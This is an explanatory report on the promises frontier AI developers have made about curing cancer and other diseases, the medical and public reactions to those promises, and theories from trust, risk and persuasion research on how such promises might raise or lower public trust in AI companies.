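# Promises to cure disease and public trust in AI

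## What is being asked, and what trust means

For years, leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have said that AI will cure cancer and most other diseases. When Anthropic (2026), one of those companies, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, curing disease was their most common hope for AI. But respondents trusted AI companies less than any other institution in the survey to make decisions about AI.

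The relationship between these two facts is not obvious. Hearing such a promise might raise people's trust in AI and its makers, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models are usually called frontier AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on the safety of such models, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of its affiliates. A law needs a precise threshold so that it can be enforced. The looser meaning is enough for opinion research, since hardly anyone who answers a poll about "AI companies" is thinking of a count of operations.

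Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define, but it roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), compares the companies' definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, based on how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI".

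On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Many experts disagreed, partly over what the term means. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how researchers in the 1990s rallied around the idea of machines with general skills, while many people now use the term for something superhuman, or even conscious. People who answer a poll question about AGI may therefore have quite different machines in mind.

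### Trust and its three grounds

The most useful definition of trust for this subject comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as people's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it.

This distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, which is why nobody trusts him with it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because she knows a powerful manager would punish any foul play. She has little to lose, so she does not need to trust the colleague.

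The earlier literature gave anywhere from one to ten reasons why one party trusts another. Mayer and colleagues reviewed it and reduced the reasons to three.

Ability is skill in a particular domain. You let the mechanic who fixed your brakes last year fix them again, but you don't ask him to do your taxes.

Benevolence means that the other party wants good things for you, regardless of what it earns from them. A friend who sells cars shows benevolence by telling you to keep your old one for another year.

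Integrity means keeping to principles that the person deciding whether to trust you finds acceptable. A shopkeeper shows integrity by running after a stranger to return the twenty-dollar bill the stranger left on the counter. A company that puts profit above everything else, even with complete consistency, has no integrity in the eyes of someone who rejects that principle.

(The list is older than management research. Mayer and colleagues point out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a close parallel in a speaker's intelligence, goodwill and character.)

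The three can vary separately, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust other people in general. In the model, this readiness is a stable trait.

A disease-cure promise is a developer's public statement that AI will cure or end major diseases, with or without a date. It is mostly a claim about the technology's ability. Mayer and colleagues give a comparable example of a young employee sizing up a possible mentor. If the mentor knows the profession and the company thoroughly, the employee learns that help is possible, but not whether she will get it.

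A listener might still infer some benevolence from the promise, because these executives talked about cancer when they could have talked about advertising revenue. But she would have to go beyond the claim itself. She can't learn from "AI will cure cancer" who will get the cure, what it will cost, or whether the company would work on it if there were no money in it.

A promise reveals even less about integrity, because people judge integrity partly by whether a party's actions match its words, and a promise supplies only the words. Until the company acts, the listener can judge its integrity only by its record on other matters or by her opinion of companies in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to see the problem in much the same way. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports him as saying that only actually curing cancer will win people's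 trust.

Even as a claim about ability, the promise covers less than it might seem to. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" needs a second half: "trust them to do what?" Finding a cancer drug would not show that a company can keep a powerful AI system under control, or that it should have a say in how schools use chatbots. Someone could believe the promise about cancer and still not want the company making those decisions. The two survey findings at the start therefore do not contradict each other, because they concern different tasks.

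The model describes trust between two specific parties in a workplace, and the paper warns that it may not apply in other settings. It does not cover trust in a whole social system. A mentor knows her protégé, but OpenAI doesn't know most of the people who answer polls about it. It is probably safer to use the three grounds to sort the evidence than to predict it.

### Four attitudes that polls run together

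A passage in Fortune (2026) shows how easily different attitudes get mixed up. As evidence that the public is sceptical, it cites a Gallup survey on trust in businesses' use of AI, a Pew survey on the impact people expect from AI over two decades, and a Quinnipiac poll on how often people trust AI itself. All three are relevant to the public mood, but a promise of cures could change the answers to one without changing the others.

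One attitude is trust in AI as a tool. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures it by asking how strongly people agree that they trust chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, and averaging the answers. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) measures trust in an AI assistant that analyses Reddit posts, using three statements each about its ability, benevolence and integrity. Respondents say, for instance, whether the assistant is honest and whether it has their best interests in mind.

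The 1995 definition fits software awkwardly because, strictly, it applies only to a party that seems to act of its own will. Mayer and colleagues say, for example, that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Researchers usually defend using the definition for software by arguing that people attribute human qualities to interactive systems anyway, so studies can ask about those perceptions whether or not the software has those qualities. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) repeats this defence.

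Trust in AI companies is different from trust in their tools. In practice, people can rely on a tool every day and think poorly of the company that made it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, a 2026 paper on trust in AI as a moral relationship, argues that the two kinds of trust belong together, because trust in AI is only possible if the people who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity. That may be right about what trust ought to rest on.

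*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* measures trust in AI companies by averaging three items: how far people trust the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. The item on profits is mainly about motives, and the item on control is about ability. All three are put on a scale from 1 to 7, where "no" counts as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. A respondent who is certain that the companies can control their systems (7), certain that they put profits first (1), and in the middle on general trust (4) averages 4, the same as someone who is unsure about everything. If a promise to cure disease raised a respondent's opinion of the companies' ability and lowered her opinion of their motives, her average might not change.

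Another attitude is the expectation that AI will do some good. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a Pew Research Center report, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) ask whether AI in health and medicine would make outcomes for patients better or worse. This attitude is the closest to the promise to cure disease, and someone can expect a cure from a company they dislike.

The last is acceptance, meaning readiness to use or permit a technology. The Pew researchers also ask about this separately, checking whether people are open to AI doing particular healthcare tasks, alone or with a human checking. Acceptance can be high where trust in the makers is low, for the same reason that the employee could work with a colleague she distrusted. A patient may take a pill from a firm she thinks is crooked, because a regulator has tested the pill. People may also use a technology because their job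 requires it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes Americans as using chatbots in growing numbers while worrying deeply about what AI will do to human life.

The same person can be high on one attitude and low on another. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an Israeli lawyer who uses AI to review contracts and save time, but who also asks, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The lawyer's acceptance of AI is high, but their expectation of where it leads is rather gloomy. A pollster who asked only about use would count this lawyer as an enthusiast.

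### What would count as an answer

To show that promises to cure disease change trust, one needs evidence that the promises caused the change, not just a correlation. For example, Anthropic found that people who use AI at work every day worry less about losing jobs to it than people who never use it. Using AI may reduce worry, or people who worry less may be more likely to start using it. Anthropic suspects something like the second explanation for why its heaviest users worry less about every harm on the list.

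Anyone who studies promises faces the same problem. Suppose people who have heard an executive predict the end of cancer trust AI companies more than people who haven't. Those who heard it probably follow technology news, and they may have already liked the companies. To measure the prediction's effect, a researcher would need to know how much the same people would trust the companies if they had never heard it, and nobody can observe that directly.

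*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) studied employees' trust in top management over 14 months, including a nine-month quasi-experiment, in which employees were not randomly assigned to the treatment. A new appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised their trust in management through their views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. The study therefore covers what caused trust to change, how the change happened and over what period, but it tested something management did rather than something it promised to do.

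The size of a change matters as well. Anthropic's survey has a national sampling error of plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, so a survey that large could detect real shifts that are too small to matter. How long a change lasts is also important, since an effect that is gone by the next morning will not influence an election. So is whose trust changes, because a promise might win over people who already use AI and annoy everyone else, and the average would hide both effects.

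No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can indicate which way a promise might influence people and under what conditions, but not how strongly. A flexible enough theory can also explain a rise in trust as well as it explains a fall.

Surveys measure opinion in real populations, but they have well-known problems. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that results depend heavily on question wording, the choice of people to ask, and timing. They also criticize the lack of good tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over the years. Their database holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, and the vast majority of the opinion questions concern what people think about AI rather than how they feel about it or what they will do. Most of the work they review is from North America and Europe, so it offers little evidence about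 the rest of the world. Even a perfect tracking study would show only that trust had changed, not why, because between survey rounds the public hears about cures but also about layoffs, lawsuits and new models.

Experiments are much better at showing cause. In a framing experiment, researchers give groups of people different accounts of the same subject and compare their opinions afterwards. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference between large enough groups almost certainly comes from the text. But such studies often measure opinion minutes after people have read one short passage. Many participants will also have heard, long before they signed up, that AI is going to cure cancer. The experiment then measures the effect of hearing it once more, which could be much smaller than the effect of hearing it for years, or even the opposite.

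Historical cases such as nuclear power and genetic engineering cover longer periods than experiments do, and they show how people voted, protested and refused to buy products as well as how they answered surveys. But there are only a few such cases, and in each one accidents, prices and party politics could also have influenced the public's reaction. These cases can show how a public has reacted before, but it is much harder to tell from them how much of the reaction was due to the promises.

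## What AI developers have promised about disease, and the reactions

The longest and most carefully hedged promise to cure disease is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. It describes what might happen to health, poverty, government and work once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies, each able to work alone for weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and his forecasts cover only the five to ten years after it arrives.

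The essay's best-known estimate is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into those five to ten years. Amodei guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talented researchers is holding back discoveries, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. He doesn't go as high as a hundred times because cells and animals take time to grow, and some experiments have to wait for the results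 of others.

His forecasts differ a lot by disease. For cancer, he wrote that cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible", though some rare cancers would remain. He expected doctors to prevent Alzheimer's, but thought that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He listed heart disease under "improved treatment". He wrote that most mental illness could "probably" be cured, but noted that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He expected the list to prove wrong in its details.

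Amodei also explained why he had mostly avoided the subject until then. He wrote that AI companies that talk about all the amazing benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists".

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a much shorter version on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025, saying, "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease." The Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the race to build ever more powerful AI, later played the clip on its podcast. Hassabis hedged that statement, but when the interviewer asked whether he meant the end of disease, he answered that it was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so.

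OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his best-known statement about curing disease in *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 post on his blog: "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. He wrote that the same computing power might instead give every student on earth a personal tutor and, since nobody wants to choose between the two, concluded "let's go build". The post mentions cancer mainly as a reason to build data centres. In another post that year, he wrote that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases". He gives no date for a cure in either post and doesn't explain how AI would find one.

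People around the industry sometimes made bolder claims. At the 2025 launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, Oracle's executive chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the project could lead to a cancer vaccine and that AI could devise one within 48 hours (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*).

### August 2026: "actually curing cancer"

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. On 11 August, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was meeting potential investors and telling them that its growing work in healthcare and biology would improve public sentiment about AI. PYMNTS covered the report in *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*.

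Four days later, Amodei took up the same subject in a long post on X. Willison (2026) reproduced the central passage on his blog. Amodei wrote that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the tech industry, and that the causes go back decades. He did not think a glitzy marketing campaign would win them back. He wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that "most people think it is deceptive", but that "actually curing cancer" would regain their trust. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

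Amodei claims in this passage that most people find the promise deceptive and that a real cure would win their trust, but he cites no survey for either claim. An OpenAI employee immediately objected to the second claim, in a reply that appears in Constantin (2026), *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. She pointed out that the drug industry constantly delivers medical advances and is still among the least trusted industries. She thought people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power. Nearly everything on her list concerns benevolence or integrity, while a cure is mainly evidence of ability. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that the only way forward was to make AI widely available.

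Ma reports that Amodei saw "early glimmers" of results in biology, but planned to avoid empty promises and talk honestly about the risks until there were real accomplishments. He thought honesty would be no worse for public trust than ignoring risks that people can sense for themselves, and possibly better.

About a week later, Altman attacked the promise on different grounds. He told the podcaster David Senra that some people in AI effectively offer the world a cure for all disease and cheap goods "in exchange for people giving up their autonomy". He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and presented it as a letter to "dear peasants", who would get their cure for cancer and leave all the decisions to others. Altman named nobody, but The New World, in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, took his target to be Amodei and accused Altman of a U-turn because of his own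 earlier statement about 10 gigawatts.

The charge of a U-turn is only partly fair. In the remarks that The New World quotes, Altman doesn't dispute that AI could cure cancer, or how soon. He objects to the terms on which a few companies might hand out the cure. Amodei didn't propose such terms in the passage about cancer, but Altman's worry is real, since a promise of a cure leaves open what the company will want in return.

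### November 2026: "relics of the past"

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that tells investors about the company and its risks, on 26 October (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In an accompanying letter, the seven co-founders wrote that AI, "if managed well", could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", a passage Anthropic put at the top of its IPO website. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the longer version, in which the founders say they believe AI *will* profoundly accelerate progress in biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. They state the acceleration firmly but present the cures only as a possibility, without a date. They also warn of biological weapons and economic disruption.

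On 10 November Anthropic began its roadshow, the presentations at which a company pitches its shares. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Most of the attention went to one sentence in the roadshow video, which runs for about 42 minutes. Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added that "if we do this right" humanity could enter an age of miracles.

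The deadline was similar to the one Amodei gave in 2024, when he wrote that his whole list might come true in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI arrived early, which means between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But he no longer said that powerful AI had to arrive first, though perhaps he thought it was about to. He also dropped the exceptions for some remaining cancers and for Alzheimer's patients whose brains might not recover, and he now predicted that heart disease would disappear rather than that it would get "improved treatment". The only qualifier he kept was "I think". He did not use "potentially", as the founders had in the same offering to investors.

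The statement also fits poorly with the August post, in which Amodei called the cancer promise a cliché that most people find deceptive. Less than three months later, he made a bigger promise. A sympathetic reader could say that he had only promised to avoid empty promises and sincerely believes this one. Investors also have a legitimate interest in what the chief executive expects the technology to do. But the public could watch the video too, and he had already described how people react to such claims.

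Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, transcribes the next lines of the video, in which Amodei said that the company that "gets the risks right" will have the "license to operate". In other words, society will let a company build the benefits if it trusts how the company handles the dangers. Amodei did not say in the video that curing diseases would earn the public's trust. Reece, a blogger, called Amodei's argument the most compelling case for Anthropic's approach he had seen, but doubted it would work. He thought too much doom and gloom would leave people trusting no AI company.

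Doctors and drug developers were much more critical. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. The cardiologist Eric Topol also used the word "impossible" in a reply included in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), a collection of hostile reactions compiled by a long-standing critic of the AI companies. Topol's criticism is useful evidence because he supports medical AI. He wrote that he was "very optimistic" about what it would do for health, and The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as a self-declared "superfan" of Hassabis.

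Several people compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked what the difference was, since both had used "can" to mean that something might one day be possible. The difference is fairly large. Holmes told investors that a machine already worked when it didn't, and a jury convicted her of fraud. Amodei made a forecast, which can turn out badly wrong without being a lie. Still, the comparison shows that these people were questioning his honesty as well as his knowledge of medicine.

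### What limits the speed

Most of the critics started with clinical trials. A new drug must pass laboratory and animal tests, then several rounds of human trials, before a regulator approves it. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, called "randomized human proof" the long pole in the tent, meaning the step that delays everything else. In other replies that Marcus collected, Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, wrote that a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought a realistic goal was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they do with HIV. An anonymous account wrote that the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of ten years, and a mean of fourteen, to get from the first human trial to approval. The count deserves some caution because the poster is unnamed, but if it is right,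 a drug moving at the median pace would need to be in human trials already to meet Amodei's deadline.

Amodei had answered this objection two years earlier. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge studies to see the benefit. When a drug works very well, researchers can detect the benefit in a much smaller trial and regulators move faster, as they did when they approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. He thought about a year per drug was feasible, with many drugs in trials at the same time and a few tries for each.

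That is a good answer for some diseases. If a drug made advanced tumours vanish in most patients, doctors would not need ten years to notice. The answer is much weaker for Alzheimer's, which Amodei predicted would be prevented. To test whether a drug prevents a disease of old age, researchers have to give it to healthy people and wait, however good the drug is. The COVID trials were quick partly because the virus was infecting so many people that researchers could compare the groups within months. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will replace some of the waiting, but researchers would first have to show that these are reliable. Constantin reports that the founders' letter gives a more modest example of progress, in which drug companies use Anthropic's help to write up a clinical trial in minutes instead of months. This speeds up the paperwork but does not shorten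 the part of the trial that involves patients.

Ricks's other objection was that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page". Rich Law, another critic in Marcus's collection, said that data exists for less than 1% of biology, and expected AI to deliver a few better drugs slightly faster. The physician Emilia Javorsky, of the Future of Life Institute, explained on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast why missing data matters so much. AI is very good at spotting breast cancer because radiologists have labelled huge numbers of mammograms for it to learn from, and good at predicting whether a new compound will be toxic because chemists have large libraries of compounds with known effects. In mathematics and physics, it can work from known rules. Biology, she said, has no such rules to start from, so AI cannot use them to make up for missing data.

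Amodei replies that it is wrong to see AI as a way of analysing data. He imagines it as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has lab robots or human assistants run them, and invents new ways to measure things, so it could produce the missing data itself.

That addresses the missing data through more experiments, but Javorsky thinks experiments are what's scarce. She said there are already too few lab benches, pipettes and patients for the number of scientists. By some estimates, the doubling time of medical knowledge has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days, yet the number of new treatments that reach patients has stayed roughly flat. She would have expected more treatments if intelligence were the bottleneck.

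Amodei and Javorsky probably disagree most about whether medicine is held back by a lack of good ideas or by the time it takes to test them. Amodei's CRISPR story suggests that a brilliant idea can go unused for decades because nobody connects the pieces, and more intelligence would help with that. Javorsky's flat line suggests that ideas pile up faster than anyone can test them. Both could be true, since her figure for medical knowledge is little evidence of its quality, and great findings could be scarce even if ordinary ones are plentiful. But Amodei's examples are all discoveries that eventually succeeded, so they can't show how many clever ideas failed once somebody tried them in a living body.

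Javorsky said that each advance in cancer science has made the disease look more complicated. Different parts of one tumour behave differently, the disease involves the immune system and the blood supply, and it changes as it grows. Even specialists find the word "cure" vague. Amodei concedes much of this, calling cancer likely the hardest of these diseases to destroy completely. He put his hopes in drugs that catch it very early and in treatment tailored to each tumour's genes.

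He also wrote that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so humans were on course to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. A steady fall of 2% a year lowers the death rate by about 64% after 50 years and about 87% after 100, which is enough for "most" but not much more. Even compressing a full century of progress at that pace would therefore fall short of his 95%, and further short of making cancer a "relic".

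The case for curing mental illness is thinner. Amodei listed several routes, including new drugs, finer tools for measuring and altering brain activity, and AI coaching. He guessed that together they would cure or prevent most mental illness within a hundred years even without AI. His critics mostly dismissed this without an argument, and Marcus called the timeline "absolute fantasy".

Javorsky's last objection is about money. She put spending on the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at more than $540 billion in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion for the US National Cancer Institute. Venture funding for new ideas in biotechnology was meanwhile at a ten-year low. She worries that people with cancer are waiting for a future machine while work that could help them now is underfunded. Altman's "let's go build" implies the opposite view, that with enough computing power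 nobody has to choose. Her figures somewhat overstate the gap, since they compare an industry's spending for every purpose with one public agency's budget and leave out what drug companies spend. The $540 billion also would not go to cancer research if the data centres were cancelled. But when someone promises a cure as a reason to build data centres, it is reasonable to ask whether data centres are the quickest way to get one.

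### What AI had delivered by December 2026

Two days after the video, TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* pointed out that AI had not cured cancer or any other disease. It had produced useful tools and helped develop some drugs that reached human trials. In 2025 researchers published a mid-stage trial of rentosertib, which the company Insilico Medicine had designed with its AI software to treat a scarring lung disease. Lung capacity improved at the highest dose, but the trial had only 71 patients and lasted twelve weeks. Late that year the drug company Takeda reported success in late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered with the help of computer simulation and machine learning. Both drugs are treatments rather than cures, and neither came from a general-purpose model like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

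That fits a prediction Ricks had made in March 2026, well before the video. In an interview that Angelo reports, he said that language models learn from human language and are "not particularly good" at biology or chemistry, and that the future lies in many narrow models. Eli Lilly uses AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. But Ricks estimated that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery. Amodei regards the same system as a proof of principle, because it beat decades of careful modelling by humans. The two men agree on what AlphaFold did but disagree about how much of the remaining work is like predicting protein structures.

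Ricks's remark about language models was already becoming outdated by the autumn. In the founders' letter, Anthropic said that its model Claude had begun to make biological discoveries directly, including a "molecular machine" that might become a tool for gene editing. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company's biology work had moved beyond computer evaluations and that its aims included treatments for rare diseases. In October Claude designed small proteins meant to bind to scorpion toxins, and two outside companies tested 211 of them in the laboratory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026).

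This is impressive work for a system trained mostly on text, and it is evidence that Anthropic's model can do biology. But it is a very early step. Anthropic did not yet have a medicine that patients could take, and a protein that sticks to a toxin in a laboratory may not stop the toxin in an animal, let alone in a person.

In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted significant progress in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months and said AI might eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot.

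### Investors, scientists and voters

The developers wrote most of these statements for particular audiences. Amodei's essay was for readers willing to follow a long argument about the limits of experiments. Altman made his statement about 10 gigawatts in a post about OpenAI's building plans, which The Decoder, in *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth*, connected to a planned $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia. The "relics" sentence was for people deciding whether to buy shares. An investor can be happy to bet on a 10% chance of an enormous success. Someone with cancer reads the same sentence as news about her own life, and a scientist reads it as a claim about how fast biology can advance.

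The statements all spread beyond their first audiences. Altman had said "maybe", but The Independent reported that AI "could be close to curing cancer". In November an X user posted the medical passage from Anthropic's video, writing above it that the chief executive predicts these diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". The post had 2.45 million views by the time Marcus copied it. Topol's objection had 126,000 views and Ricks's had 88,600, while a one-line joke about Theranos by the virologist Angela Rasmussen had 265,000. These figures count views rather than people, but the claim clearly spread much further than the medical objections to it.

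Within two days the forecast had also been reported in other languages. Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) presented it to Spanish health workers as a hollow promise. On 20 November CBS News, in *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, quoted the founders' milder sentence with "potentially" intact, but introduced it by telling readers that curing diseases was the company's plan for making a profit. Singh's *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* recounts that Amodei had talked the day before, at the company's stock-market debut, about his father and a treatment that came too late for him. The general public could therefore hear about Amodei's grief and the company's business model within 24 hours, and could draw quite different conclusions about the company's motives.

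The promise of a cure may also have swayed at least one lawmaker with a vote on AI law. Tristan Harris, who hosts the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, recalled that before a closed forum on AI in the US Senate, Senate staff told him about a senator with cancer in the family, for whom the hope of a cure seemed to outweigh any reason to slow AI down. Harris campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and he told the story from memory to illustrate his own argument.

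Hardly any of the reactions to the November video came from people chosen to represent the public. The doctors and drug developers know far more about clinical trials than most voters do, and they had a professional reason to be annoyed. Marcus picked replies that suited his case and introduced some of them as his favourites. Journalists prefer to report disagreement rather than indifference, and people who saw the clip and felt nothing didn't post about it. A few posts mention trust directly. One critic, Alheli Picazo, wrote that the more fantastical these predictions become, "the stronger the case against trusting them or their product". She may well speak for millions of people, but 300 likes are not enough to show that. Likewise, only evidence from a cross-section of the public could confirm or refute Amodei's own claim that most people find the cancer promise deceptive.

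## How a promise could raise or lower trust: the theory

Amodei believes that most people find the cancer promise deceptive. Research on risk, advertising and bargaining suggests several ways the promise could seem deceptive, but also ways it could make people view AI and the companies behind it more favorably.

### Benefits that make a risk look smaller

A technology's usefulness is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If anything, benefits and dangers tend to go together, because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. But people tend to see more beneficial things as less risky. For example, they tend to rate cigarettes as very risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines as very beneficial and not very risky.

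Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explained this by a mental shortcut called the affect heuristic. Weighing the pros and cons of a technology is hard work, so people judge both its risks and its benefits by their general feeling about it, which psychologists call affect. Someone who warms to nuclear power because it reduces oil imports will also judge it to be safer, although she has learned nothing about reactors.

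The researchers first asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had only around five seconds per item. These hurried students linked high risk with low benefit more strongly, as expected if people rely on feelings when they have no time to think. The average correlation between the two ratings was -0.37 for the hurried students and -0.12 for the others.

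Their second experiment is closer to a disease-cure promise. In it, 213 Oregon students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any.

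Readers' responses varied a lot around that average. Across all the texts, readers changed the rating the text was about in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, they changed the other rating as predicted in 45% of cases, left it unchanged in 31%, and changed it in the opposite direction in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points on average, a modest but fairly solid effect, but texts that played down the benefits did not make the technologies seem riskier. If the same is true of AI, a disappointing decade in cancer research might make AI somewhat less appealing without making it look more dangerous.

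The replication did not settle why the effect occurs. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original team showed that feelings link the two judgements. Readers might instead reason that regulators would not allow something dangerous into such wide use.

A promise to cure cancer could have a larger effect, because a cure is more moving than any benefit in these texts. The text in favour of nuclear power, for example, described fuel supplies and economic growth. But the participants read texts from researchers, not from a company with something to sell, and they rated technologies rather than the firms that make them. Someone could decide that AI is safer than she thought and still suspect AI companies of cutting corners. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed research on the link between trust and perceived risk, mostly based on surveys, and concluded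 that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group.

### A shared goal and a suspected motive

A promise could also improve people's opinion of the company directly, by suggesting benevolence. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) points out that people trust doctors partly because they believe doctors share their concerns. Almost everyone has lost somebody to cancer or is afraid of getting it, so a company that wants to end cancer shares a goal with nearly all its listeners. Amodei's story about his father probably builds this kind of trust better than any forecast, because it gives people a reason to think he cares.

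But listeners also know what a company gains if they believe its promise. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and how they use this knowledge to respond. A shopper who has heard before that a sofa is "on sale today only" may ignore the deadline, and she may also revise her opinion of the shop. The model covers both reactions, since people use a sales attempt to judge the seller as well as the product. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reviews the work this idea has inspired.

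The sentence about "relics of the past" appeared in a video made to sell shares, so the motive was obvious. A car dealer who gains from telling you that a car uses little fuel may still be telling the truth, and you can look it up. Nobody can yet check a promise of a cure in ten years, so listeners have to rely much more on what they think of the speaker. Eiser and White's British surveys about mobile phones and contaminated building land suggest that this puts companies at a disadvantage, because respondents rated scientists and doctors high on trust and businesses and government low.

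People who merely discount a promise trust the company as much as they did before. Trust falls only if they conclude something bad about the company from the fact that it made the promise. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems describe this kind of backfire in a 2026 conference paper on "washing", the practice of advertising virtues a company doesn't really have. They argue that once customers suspect washing, the message does harm instead of good. Their paper adapts Friestad and Wright's model to washing, so it explains how a backfire could happen but can't show how often one does.

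### Cheap talk

Economists have a stricter test for how much a promise should change a listener's mind. They call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy for the speaker to make when it is false as when it is true. "I'm a hard worker" is cheap talk in a job interview, because a lazy applicant can say it just as easily. A medical degree is different, because someone who knows no medicine would find it very hard to get one.

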